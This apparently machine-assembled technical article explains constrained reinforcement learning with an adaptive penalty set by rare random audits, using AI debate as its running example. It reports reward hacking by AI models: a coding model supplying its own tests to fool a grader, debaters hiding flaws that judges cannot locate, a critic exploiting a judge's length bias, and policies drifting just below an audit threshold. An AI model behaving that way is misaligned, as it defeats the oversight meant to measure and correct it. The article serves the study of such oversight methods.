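# Constrained reinforcement learning with an adaptive penalty when violations are measured by rare audits

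## Training against violations that only rare audits reveal

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some forbidden behaviour below a set rate. A common method penalises the behaviour, raising the penalty during training while the behaviour is too frequent and lowering it once the behaviour is rare enough. To do this, the trainer must measure how often the behaviour occurs. Sometimes only a slow and thorough check can distinguish a forbidden episode from an acceptable one, and the trainer can run that check on perhaps one episode in fifty. It is hard to make the adjustable penalty work with so little information.

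### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical score called a reward, and arrives in a new state (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). The agent learns to seek a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. For a language model, the policy is the network, whose parameters θ determine the probability of every possible response to a prompt. An episode is one complete run, from the opening prompt to the final score.

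Policy gradient methods raise the probability of whatever scored well. The trainer samples a batch of episodes, scores them and moves the parameters a small step; one such round is an update. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, write the direction of the step for a language model as

g = Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ the response to it, and πθ(yᵢ | xᵢ) the probability of that response under the current policy. The gradient term is the change of parameters that would make the response more likely. The advantage Aᵢ is, in its simplest form, the reward of the response minus the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. Responses above the mean become more likely and those below it less likely. Nothing in the formula depends on how a response earned its reward, so a response that fooled the scorer gets the same push as one that deserved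 its score.

### Debates with flaws that nobody can locate

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a way to score answers that are too hard for a person to check unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question before a weaker judge. In the formal version in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the systems take turns making arguments, and a human judge decides whether the transcript proves the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater defends one of two opposing statements for three rounds, may not concede, and aims primarily to win. The hope is that each side can attack the weakest part of the other's case until the dispute narrows to a claim small enough for the judge to settle.

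Debate can also supply the reward for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model in two roles on mathematics problems: a generator that writes a solution and a critic that argues against it. A weaker, frozen model judged each exchange eight times. The generator's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic's was the remainder. Without a critic, reward kept climbing while accuracy fell, because the generator had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, accuracy held up for much longer and peaked about two percentage points higher, which closed 45% of the gap to training on the true answers. But in early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues could measure such failures because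 mathematics problems have an answer key, which many of the questions for which people want debate lack.

Debate can also fail without such a bias in the judge, because of the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano described it in *Debate update* (2020), which reported on debates over physics questions with human debaters and human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but nearly every step is sound, and the honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being the flawed one. A dishonest critic can say the same about an honest argument of similar length, so the judge cannot tell the two cases apart.

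Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has published its factors, although standard tests prove that it is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks some number X, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false. An opponent who could reliably identify the false one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano offer this as a toy case, but they also give a general recipe. The dishonest debater makes a natural-sounding supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong, then repeats the move many times. A wrong answer ends up resting on a number of false claims, and even the debater who made them cannot say which ones are false.

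Theorists have since narrowed the problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater splits a question into subclaims and the other only has to assign them probabilities. This avoids obfuscation for questions that split in a sufficiently stable way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of questions with stronger guarantees, and an example in it shows the limit of that class. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on it support it, and a debater asserts that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the debater has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so an opponent who checks one supposedly supportive paper at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misdescribed one. If the debater instead asserts that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misdescribed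 paper can change the answer, and the opponent would have to check all 50. The new protocol lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is this fragile, so honest arguments of that kind lose too. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can manage with substantially fewer checks.

### Checking a few transcripts in depth

Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in their physics arguments except by checking every step. This is slow but possible, since a trainer can give a transcript to experts, or run a strong checker over all of its steps, to learn whether it hides a flaw. Such a check is an audit, and a transcript with a hidden flaw is a violation. Nobody can audit every debate in a large training run, but a trainer can audit a random few and cut the reward wherever an audit finds a flaw.

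Rare audits can discourage violations if the penalty is large enough, as with tax inspections. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes this reasoning from Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of punishment. If audits cover a fraction q of episodes and each caught violation carries a penalty F, the average penalty per violation is qF, and violations no longer raise the average score once qF exceeds the gain from them. At q = 2%, F has to be more than fifty times the gain. The model need not reason about punishment, since training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well on average.

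*Audit Where Hacks Pay* describes an experiment in which a penalty failed to stop cheating under random audits. A small language model learning to solve programming problems had found that it could supply its own test function, which the grader then ran. At the start, about 24% of its attempts cheated this way. The researchers audited a random third of the passing attempts with the real tests, scoring a caught cheat −2.5 and an undetected one 3.5. By the end of training, 46% to 56% of attempts were cheats, largely because cheating still scored higher on average than failing honestly. The audits took an average of about 2 points from a cheat (a third of 6), but an honest failure scored 3 points less than a pass. The same penalty did stop the cheating when the researchers audited whole groups of attempts, starting with those with the fewest passes, where every cheat lost the full 6 points.

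Raising the fine to make up for rare audits can cause a different problem, in which a few heavily fined samples dominate each training update. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on scores from a cheap reward model, audited random responses with better reward models, and fined responses that the cheap one had overrated by more than a tolerance. They held the expected fine constant by pairing audits of 2%, 5% and 20% of responses with fines of 50, 20 and 5. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time with 20% audits, 67.2% with 2% audits, and 66.6% with no audits. The 2% audits did halve the share of the reward gain that the better reward models did not support. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the weak result at 2% to the few large fines dominating updates.

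The same experiments give a weak reason to choose audits at random. When audits fell on responses above a fixed threshold, slightly more responses than expected gathered just below it, as if the policy were learning to avoid the check, though the effect was statistically uncertain. Random selection also makes the share of violations among the audited transcripts an unbiased estimate of the share among all of them. A trainer can therefore choose a tolerable rate of violations and adjust the penalty according to the measured rate, instead of guessing F before training, when nobody knows how much a hidden flaw will gain.

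### The constraint and its multiplier

The usual mathematical frame for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and action alone. In a debate, the state is the transcript so far and the action is the next piece of text. The standard reference for the constrained version is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput, that optimises one of them within limits on the others. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use the form common in reinforcement learning:

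maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Let J(π) be the expected reward of policy π, C(π) its expected cost, and d the budget. The trainer records cost separately from reward. Suppose an episode costs 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and the current policy produces a violation in an episode with probability p. The expected cost is then 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, so the constraint C(π) ≤ d becomes p ≤ d, a cap on the violation rate. This limits the average but doesn't guarantee that any single episode is free of violations. The constraint can still change which policy is best. In an exercise from Bista, one policy has reward 90 and cost 12, another has reward 70 and cost 5, and the budget is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning would favor the first policy for its higher reward, but the constraint rules it out because its cost exceeds the budget.

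To solve the problem, trainers fold the constraint into the objective with a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(p − d), with λ ≥ 0

Lagrangian methods look for the policy with the highest L when λ is set to minimize L. If a policy is over budget, p − d is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit, so that policy is not selected. If a policy is under budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The selected policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that stay within budget.

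For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy only needs to maximise J(π) − λp. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ subtracted from the reward for each violation. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes this reduction and notes that the method converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data.

The right λ is unknown at the start, and the trainer approaches it in small steps. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(p − d), so a step downhill adds a multiple of p − d. With a measured rate in place of p, the basic rule is

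λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured rate − d))

where η is the multiplier step size. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, which would reward violations. If the measured rate were 3% against a budget of 1%, with η = 5, λ would rise by 0.1 in one update. Bista calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. *SafeDiSTL*, a method for training several agents under a shared constraint, starts from the same kind of rule, and the 2026 paper on *SafeDiSTL* treats it as an idealised template, since practical algorithms work from sampled estimates.

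### One update, step by step

In this example, a trainer generates 1,000 debates per update and can audit only 20 of them, so the audit fraction q is 2%. The trainer will tolerate a hidden flaw in ten of the 1,000 debates, so the budget d is 1%.

1. The current policy produces 1,000 debates, and the judge's verdicts supply the rewards.
2. When the debates are over, the trainer draws 20 at random and has them audited from end to end. The example assumes that an audit is always right.
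3. The trainer divides the number of flawed transcripts by 20. The result is the measured rate, a noisy estimate of p.
4. The trainer moves λ by η times the difference between the measured rate and 1%, stopping at zero.
5. The trainer takes a policy gradient step on the reward minus the new λ for each violation.

The last step is harder because 980 of the debates have no audit verdict. One remedy is to subtract λ/q, or 50λ, from the reward of each debate that fails its audit. A violation then has a 2% chance of losing 50λ, so it loses λ on average. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* supports this substitution by showing that, when advantages are simply rewards minus the group mean, the expected update depends on an audit scheme only through each violation's chance of an audit multiplied by the change in its reward. By the same arithmetic, a fixed penalty F on caught violations acts like a constant multiplier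 of qF.

Stooke and colleagues describe the loop as a feedback system, much like a thermostat. The budget is the setting, and the multiplier is the control that acts on the policy. In their equations the controller uses the policy's actual expected cost, but the trainer in this example has only an estimate from 20 transcripts.

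## Why replace a fixed penalty with an adaptive multiplier

A fixed penalty F on caught violations acts like a constant multiplier λ = qF, so choosing F means guessing the right multiplier before training begins. Becker's reasoning about crime suggests making qF larger than the gain from a violation, but this is simple to apply only if every violation gains the same amount. A hidden flaw may win a debate that the debater would otherwise lose, or it may add nothing to a case that was already winning. When gains vary like this, each value of F produces a different violation rate, and a trainer with a violation budget has to find the value of F that meets it.

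### The price of a violation

Suppose a debater hides flaws in a fraction p of its debates, starting with those where a flaw helps most, and this adds 10√p to its average reward per debate. The square root is an assumption under which the first few flaws earn a lot and later ones earn less and less. With a multiplier λ, training maximises

10√p − λp

The slope of this expression with respect to p is 5/√p − λ. Flaws become more common while the slope is positive and rarer while it is negative, so the trained policy settles where the slope is zero, at

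p = 25/λ²

For a budget of 1%, λ has to be 50. If audits cover 2% of debates, F has to be 50/0.02 = 2,500. Other penalties miss the budget:

| Fixed penalty F | Multiplier λ = qF | Violation rate | Average reward from flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 25 | 4% | 2 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 1% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.25% | 0.5 |

Halving the penalty quadruples the violation rate, and doubling it cuts the rate to a quarter of the budget. Outside this simple example, too heavy a penalty may lead the policy to stop making long or ambitious arguments if most flaws occur in them.

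A penalty that was right at the start can also become wrong. If the debater learns to hide flaws better and their reward doubles to 20√p, the penalty of 2,500 gives a violation rate of 4%, and the trainer needs a penalty of 5,000 to return to 1%. With the original reward, cutting the audit fraction from 2% to 1% without changing the penalty also raises the rate to 4%. An adaptive multiplier can correct for such changes even if no one knows the reward curve.

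The multiplier should settle at its optimal value, λ*, which is the reward gained per unit of extra budget. In the example, the best reward available under a budget d is 10√d, and the slope of that curve at d = 1% is 50, so λ* = 50. Raising the budget from 1% to 1.1% adds about 0.049 to the reward, close to 50 × 0.001 = 0.05.

Adapting the multiplier removes the need to guess the penalty but does not make it smaller. At λ = 50, the trainer still subtracts λ/q = 2,500 from each debate that fails its audit, the same as the fixed penalty that would have met the budget. In a batch of 1,000 debates at a 1% violation rate, flaws earn about 1,000 points altogether, so the penalty for one caught flaw is more than twice that amount. Wang and colleagues suspected that a few large penalties dominated the updates in their experiments with 2% audits, and an adaptive multiplier has the same problem at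 the same operating point.

### The zero duality gap

In the example, some value of λ produces the best policy within the budget, but this isn't true of every constrained optimisation problem. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that constrained reinforcement learning has a zero duality gap, the property that makes the method work.

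For a given λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(p − d) that any policy can reach. A policy within the budget has p ≤ d, so its L is at least as high as its reward. D(λ) is therefore never lower than the best reward available within the budget. The lowest value of D(λ) over all multipliers gives the tightest upper bound of this kind, and the duality gap is the distance between that bound and the best reward itself. In the debate example with a 1% budget,

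D(λ) = 25/λ + λ/100

This is 1.25 at both λ = 25 and λ = 100, and its minimum is 1, at λ = 50. The best reward within the budget is 10√0.01, which is also 1, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero whenever rewards are bounded and some policy has a violation rate strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). This is not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. Their proof blends policies. Given one policy with no violations and another with a 2% violation rate, there is a third that visits each state-action pair with a frequency halfway between the two. It earns the average of their rewards and has a violation rate of 1%. The curve of best reward against budget therefore cannot dip below a straight line between two of its points, so at any budget that meets Slater's condition, a line can touch the curve from above. The slope of that line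 is λ*. If the curve had a dip, no such line would touch it there, and no multiplier would correspond to those budgets.

The theorem also means fixed weights can reach the same trade-offs as constraints. Paternain and colleagues prefer constraints because a weight has no straightforward relation to the behaviour it produces, so tuning it by hand can be as hard as the learning problem. The same group's companion paper, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), makes this point about a constraint on the probability of staying in a safe region, which closely resembles a budget for violations. It adds that a large weight can produce a policy that is safe only because it fails to reach its goal.

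Neural networks cannot represent every policy, so in practice the gap may not be zero. Paternain and colleagues bounded this gap by an amount proportional to the network's approximation error, and the bound grows with the multiplier. They illustrated this with an agent crossing a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the constraint required the agent to avoid with 99% probability. When they solved for the best route exactly at each value of the multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy gradient step per multiplier update, it shrank more slowly. Policies that grouped many grid squares together had larger gaps, and the coarsest could not learn a successful route.

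A zero gap also does not guarantee that λ* determines a single policy. Suppose every flaw earned exactly 5 points. The best policy would put a flaw in every debate if λ were below 5 and in none if λ were above 5. At λ = 5, all violation rates would score the same, so no fixed weight would hold the rate at 1%. An adaptive multiplier would move back and forth around 5, and the policy could meet the budget only on average over many updates.

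Slater's condition also limits how large λ* can become. Take a policy with reward J₀ and a violation rate p₀ below the budget. Its value of L at λ* is J₀ + λ*(d − p₀), which cannot exceed D(λ*), and with a zero gap D(λ*) equals the best reward within the budget, V(d). Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (V(d) − J₀) / (d − p₀)

In the debate example, a policy with no flaws earns nothing from them, so the limit is 1/0.01 = 100, twice the true value of 50. As the budget approaches zero, so does the slack in the denominator, and λ* can grow very large. In this example, λ* = 5/√d, so a budget of 0.1% needs a multiplier of about 158 and a fine of about 7,900 per caught flaw, while a budget of 0.01% needs 500 and 25,000. No finite multiplier enforces a budget of zero, because the reward from an additional flaw grows without bound as the flaw rate approaches zero.

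With other reward curves, a finite multiplier can enforce a budget of zero. If every flaw earned 5 points, any multiplier above 5 would do so, even though Slater's condition fails because no policy can have a violation rate below zero. This is consistent with *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), which notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for a zero duality gap. The worst case is a budget that no policy can meet, because λ then rises without end. This would happen with a 1% budget if a debater made accidental errors in at least 2% of debates whatever it did.

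*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the zero duality gap that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the "relatively simple task of finding optimal dual variables" (the multipliers). The task fits that description when the trainer knows the violation rate at every update, as Paternain and colleagues assume in their convergence proof.

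### Fixed and adaptive weights in experiments

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues compared adaptive rules with a carefully chosen fixed weight on eight simulated robot tasks. Four tasks involved moving around a flat area while avoiding hazards, with cost limits of 10 and 25. The other four involved running as fast as possible under a speed limit, with cost limits of 25 and 400. To find the best fixed weight for each task, they trained policies with 25 weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each weight, and looked for the weight at which the average cost crossed the limit. The two adaptive methods were the basic gradient rule for the multiplier and PID control, which also reacts directly to the latest cost.

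The best weight depended heavily on the task. At a limit of 25, it ranged from 0.73 for pushing an object to 4.33 for pressing buttons. On all eight tasks it was higher at a limit of 10, as expected for a tighter limit. For reaching a goal, it was 2.31 at a limit of 25 and 4.67 at a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that reward and cost had equal influence at λ = 1, so these weights are not in units of reward.

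The comparison covered 16 combinations of task and limit. Among methods whose average cost stayed within the limit, the gradient rule had the highest average return in seven combinations, PID control in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining combination, every method exceeded the limit. Average cost was above the limit in seven combinations for the fixed weight, seven for PID control and four for the gradient rule.

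A fixed weight could also make the policy much too cautious. On Ant, a running robot with a cost limit of 25, the fixed weight gave an average cost of 0.5 and an average return of −2,602, while PID control reached a return of 3,332 at a cost of 18.6. The fixed-weight results on this task varied greatly between seeds, so a few failed runs may account for much of the difference.

Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, and they tried only one setting of PID control. Even so, the adaptive rules did about as well as, and often better than, a weight that took 250 training runs per task to find. This is good evidence for adapting the weight when the cost is available at every step, as it was in these simulations, but it doesn't show whether adaptation keeps its advantage when the trainer sees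 only a few audits.

### Penalties that start at the budget

The case for a fixed weight is stronger if the penalty applies only to violations above the budget. Such a penalty, often called a hinge penalty, changes the objective to

J(π) − κ max(0, p − d)

where κ is a fixed weight. In the debate example, nothing discourages flaws below a rate of 1%. Above 1%, the slope is 5/√p − κ, which is negative if κ is at least 50. Every weight from 50 upwards therefore gives a violation rate of exactly 1%. A weight of 25 is too small and gives 4%, but a weight of 100 does no harm, whereas doubling an ordinary fixed penalty cut the rate to 0.25%.

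*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. The hinge penalty gives the same solutions as the constraint once its weight is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact.

The penalty needs a sharp corner at the budget. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties such as the square of the excess typically become exact only as the weight goes to infinity. A squared penalty is almost flat just above the budget, so a slight excess adds almost no penalty while still earning reward. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) describes the resulting dilemma, in which small weights on a squared penalty lead to serious violations and large ones to rapid oscillation.

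A trainer using a hinge penalty needs only a weight above λ*, which is easier to supply than λ* itself, but a very large weight is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of a new policy from episodes that the previous policy produced, and they show that the worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to the weight κ. They suggest raising the weight gradually, or rescaling the advantages so that one value suits many tasks. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that a weight of 5 worked across its tasks, although the largest multiplier was intractable to estimate. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, use another exact penalty and change its weight on a preset schedule. *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) describes two general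 options. One can assume a sufficient weight from the start or search for one during optimisation, which makes the weight adaptive again.

Experiments on simulated robots do not settle which approach is better. In Zhang and colleagues' test with a four-legged robot moving in a circle, the hinge method earned a reward of 254 and a standard Lagrangian method earned 190. Their costs were 46 and 28 against a limit of 50, so the Lagrangian method kept its cost lower than necessary. But in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Dai, Ji and colleagues compared Zhang and colleagues' method with a simple Lagrangian one on eight tasks. The Lagrangian method earned more on five, and both methods kept their average costs within the limits.

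The strongest evidence for a fixed weight in language models comes from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025). It builds on Safe RLHF, which trains a chatbot to be helpful while an adaptive multiplier limits its harmfulness. A cost model scores the harmfulness of every response. Safe RLHF's developers had compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights. Pandit and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a hinge penalty of fixed weight. They also replaced the cost model, which tended to react to alarming keywords, with one they trained on 2,500 examples labelled safe or unsafe.

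Human evaluators compared the new chatbot with the Safe RLHF one on 1,172 prompts. With ties counting as half a win, the new one won 59.5% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness. To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained models with every combination and tested them on 200 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The evaluators judged these shares of the responses safe:

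| Cost model | Adaptive multiplier | Fixed hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 57.0% | 67.5% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 71.0% | 91.5% |

The hinge penalty helped with either cost model, but more with the new one. It also raised the share of responses that were both safe and helpful, so the gain did not come only from refusing more requests.

The guarantee that gives the method its name requires the trainer to know the scale of the rewards. If R is the largest possible reward, a weight of at least R/ε keeps the expected cost from exceeding the budget by more than ε. The proof also assumes that the best policy within the budget has a reward of at least zero. The weight given by this bound can be far larger than necessary. If rewards in the debate example lay between 0 and 10 and the trainer accepted an excess of 0.1 percentage points, the bound would give a weight of 10/0.001 = 10,000,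 although 50 is enough.

Pandit and colleagues chose a weight of 20 by trying several values rather than using the bound. A weight of 30 made all the responses in their test safe but many of them less helpful, while varying the weight between 3 and 10 left many responses to jailbreak prompts unsafe. They acknowledge that the right choice depends on the task. Their search was practical because a cost model could score every response. With rare audits, measuring the violation rate for each trial weight requires a separate set of audits.

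Rare audits also remove the hinge penalty's main advantage. Pandit and colleagues apply the penalty only when a batch's average cost is above the limit. With 20 audits per batch, the measured violation rate is zero if no audit finds a flaw and at least 5% if one does, so with a 1% budget the hinge penalty is on whenever an audit finds a flaw. When no audit finds one, an ordinary fixed penalty subtracts nothing either, so the two methods make the same updates. A weight of 100 would again push the violation rate down to 0.25% instead of leaving it at 1%. To regain the hinge penalty's advantage, the trainer would have to combine audits from many updates into a better estimate of the violation rate, and an adaptive multiplier would benefit from the same estimate.

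## How constrained policy optimization and PPO-Lagrangian update the policy

The multiplier sets how heavily violations are penalized, but training also needs a rule for updating the policy. That rule determines what happens after a batch with few or no known violations. The usual choices have long been constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian. CPO calculates a new multiplier at each update from the current batch alone, while PPO-Lagrangian keeps one multiplier throughout training and adjusts it slightly each time. *RECREG* (2026) and *SteinGate* (2026), two recent papers on safe reinforcement learning, still compare their methods with both.

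### CPO: a new multiplier at every update

With an ordinary adaptive multiplier, the policy can go over budget while λ is still catching up. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. Ideally, each update would pick the highest-reward policy among those that are near the current one and within the budget. But the trainer has episodes only from the current policy, so the cost of every other candidate is unknown.

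CPO estimates it from advantages. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra cost that follows from taking action a in state s, compared with the policy's average action there. The reward advantage A_R is the same quantity for reward. A candidate π′ that shifts probability towards actions with a positive cost advantage should cost more than the current policy π:

C(π′) ≈ C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

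The average is over states that π visits and actions that π′ would choose there. The discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before it. The estimate is accurate only while the two policies reach similar states, so CPO limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them to a small δ. KL divergence measures how differently the policies choose actions. *RECREG* sets δ to 0.01.

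1. From the batch, the trainer estimates the gradient g of the reward, the gradient b of the cost, and the gap c between the measured cost and the budget.
2. The trainer replaces reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, whose coefficients form a matrix H. The best change x in the parameters is then the one that maximises g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.
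3. If some x meets both conditions, the trainer solves the dual problem. It has only two unknowns, however large the network is: the multiplier λ on the cost and a second multiplier μ on the size of the change. A formula gives both, and the proposed change is x = H⁻¹(g − λb)/μ.
4. If no x meets both conditions, the trainer takes a recovery step, x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b. This lowers the cost as far as the limit on change permits and ignores the reward.
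5. The approximations may be wrong, so a line search checks the proposal against the sampled estimates and shortens the step until it passes.

To see how the multiplier responds, suppose a debater has two adjustable parameters. Raising the first by one unit improves its honest arguments and adds 3 to the reward. Raising the second by one unit makes it hide more flaws, which adds 4 to the reward and one percentage point to the violation rate. Each update can take a step of length at most 1, and the violation budget is 1%.

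| Measured rate | Change in honest skill | Change in hidden flaws | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.6% | 0.8 | −0.6 | 6.25 |
| 5% | 0 | −1 | none (recovery step) |

At a measured rate of 0%, CPO can take the step with the highest reward, even though it raises the violation rate by 0.8 points. At 1%, the whole step goes toward honest skill. At 1.6%, part of the step has to remove the excess violations. At 5%, even the longest permitted step removes only one of the four excess points, so CPO ignores reward for that update. The multiplier can jump from 0 to 6.25 between one update and the next because it doesn't depend on its earlier values.

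### The bound on violation after one update

Achiam and colleagues proved that the policy after an update satisfies

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. If the new policy's choices in a single state added 0.1 to the expected cost, the bound would allow an excess of 140. This is a worst case, and actual excesses are usually much smaller, but the number itself gives little reassurance. In a debate, a flaw in the first argument matters as much as one in the last, so the natural discount factor is 1, at which the bound is infinite.

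The proof also assumes that the trainer knows the current policy's expected cost and advantages exactly and solves the update without the straight-line approximations, and it does not cover recovery steps. Because the practical algorithm works from samples, Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin. In most of their experiments, they increased each step's cost by a learned model's estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. This also smooths out sparse costs, because a step towards danger adds to the total cost even when no harm follows.

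The experiments compared CPO with a stateful multiplier that had the same limit on policy change. Simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle or collecting apples, with a constraint on leaving a safe area or touching bombs. CPO brought the cost close to its limit and held it there, while the stateful multiplier often over- or under-corrected. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the multiplier kept roughly to its limit until about update 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose sharply before the multiplier could respond. In the two tasks with the simplest robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could sacrifice much of the reward.

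### PPO-Lagrangian: a multiplier with memory

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits policy change more simply than CPO. PPO trains on each batch several times, and once an action's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further no longer increases the objective. PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost weighted by a multiplier.

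PPO-Lagrangian uses two critics, networks that predict future totals from a state. One predicts reward and the other predicts cost, and each is used to compute the advantages for the quantity it predicts. Some earlier methods trained a single critic on reward minus the penalty. Stooke and colleagues separate the two because λ may change quickly, which would make a combined critic trained under the old λ wrong. Separate critics don't need to be retrained when only λ changes.

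The policy update uses the combined advantage

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gives the same formula in code. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. They are equal at λ = 1, and at λ = 50 they are about 2% and 98%. Without the division, a large λ would make the gradient large and could change the parameters so much that learning became unstable. The division doesn't change the ratio between the weights, so the best policy for a given λ is the same.

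After each batch, λ moves by the basic rule, so it reflects many past batches, and one unusual batch has little effect. Unlike CPO, PPO-Lagrangian requires choosing a starting value and learning rate for λ, and sometimes a cap. SafePO starts λ at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035 and smooths the updates with Adam, a standard optimiser. *RECREG* starts it at 10 or 100, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a cap of 100. Suitable values depend on the scale of the rewards, and a cap that is too low can keep violations above the budget. In the square-root example, a budget of 0.1% needs a multiplier of about 158, so a cap of 100 would leave the violation rate at 0.25%.

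### How the two compared in Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of harder tasks. A simulated robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards, and the layout changes in every episode. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) tested the algorithms on 18 such tasks with three random seeds each. The algorithms included TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a stateful multiplier with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the unconstrained method that CPO builds on. The results below are averages over all the tasks, relative to PPO without a constraint.

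| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 100% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 3% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 2% |

CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but largely by breaking the constraint. With the four-legged robot, its excess cost was slightly higher than that of unconstrained PPO. The Lagrangian methods mostly kept to the limit but lost much of their reward, and PPO-Lagrangian's return with the four-legged robot was zero. Ray and colleagues note that this contradicts the 2017 result and attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors on harder tasks. They had left out the learned failure predictor, which might have helped, and they tuned each method by hand. Achiam, who worked on both papers, recounts in the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that Safety Gym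 exposed the limits of CPO and prompted the later work with Stooke on Lagrangian methods.

TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO limit policy change in much the same way, so the gap between them in Safety Gym suggests that the advantage came from TRPO-Lagrangian's stateful multiplier. Results from a later benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), weaken that explanation. On 20 navigation tasks, many revised from Safety Gym, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met the cost limit in eight, while PPO-Lagrangian met it in 14. CPO earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in 14 of the 20. On six tasks with a speed limit, CPO met the limit in all six and PPO-Lagrangian in five. During training, CPO's cost also stayed closer to the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian's swung further above and below it.

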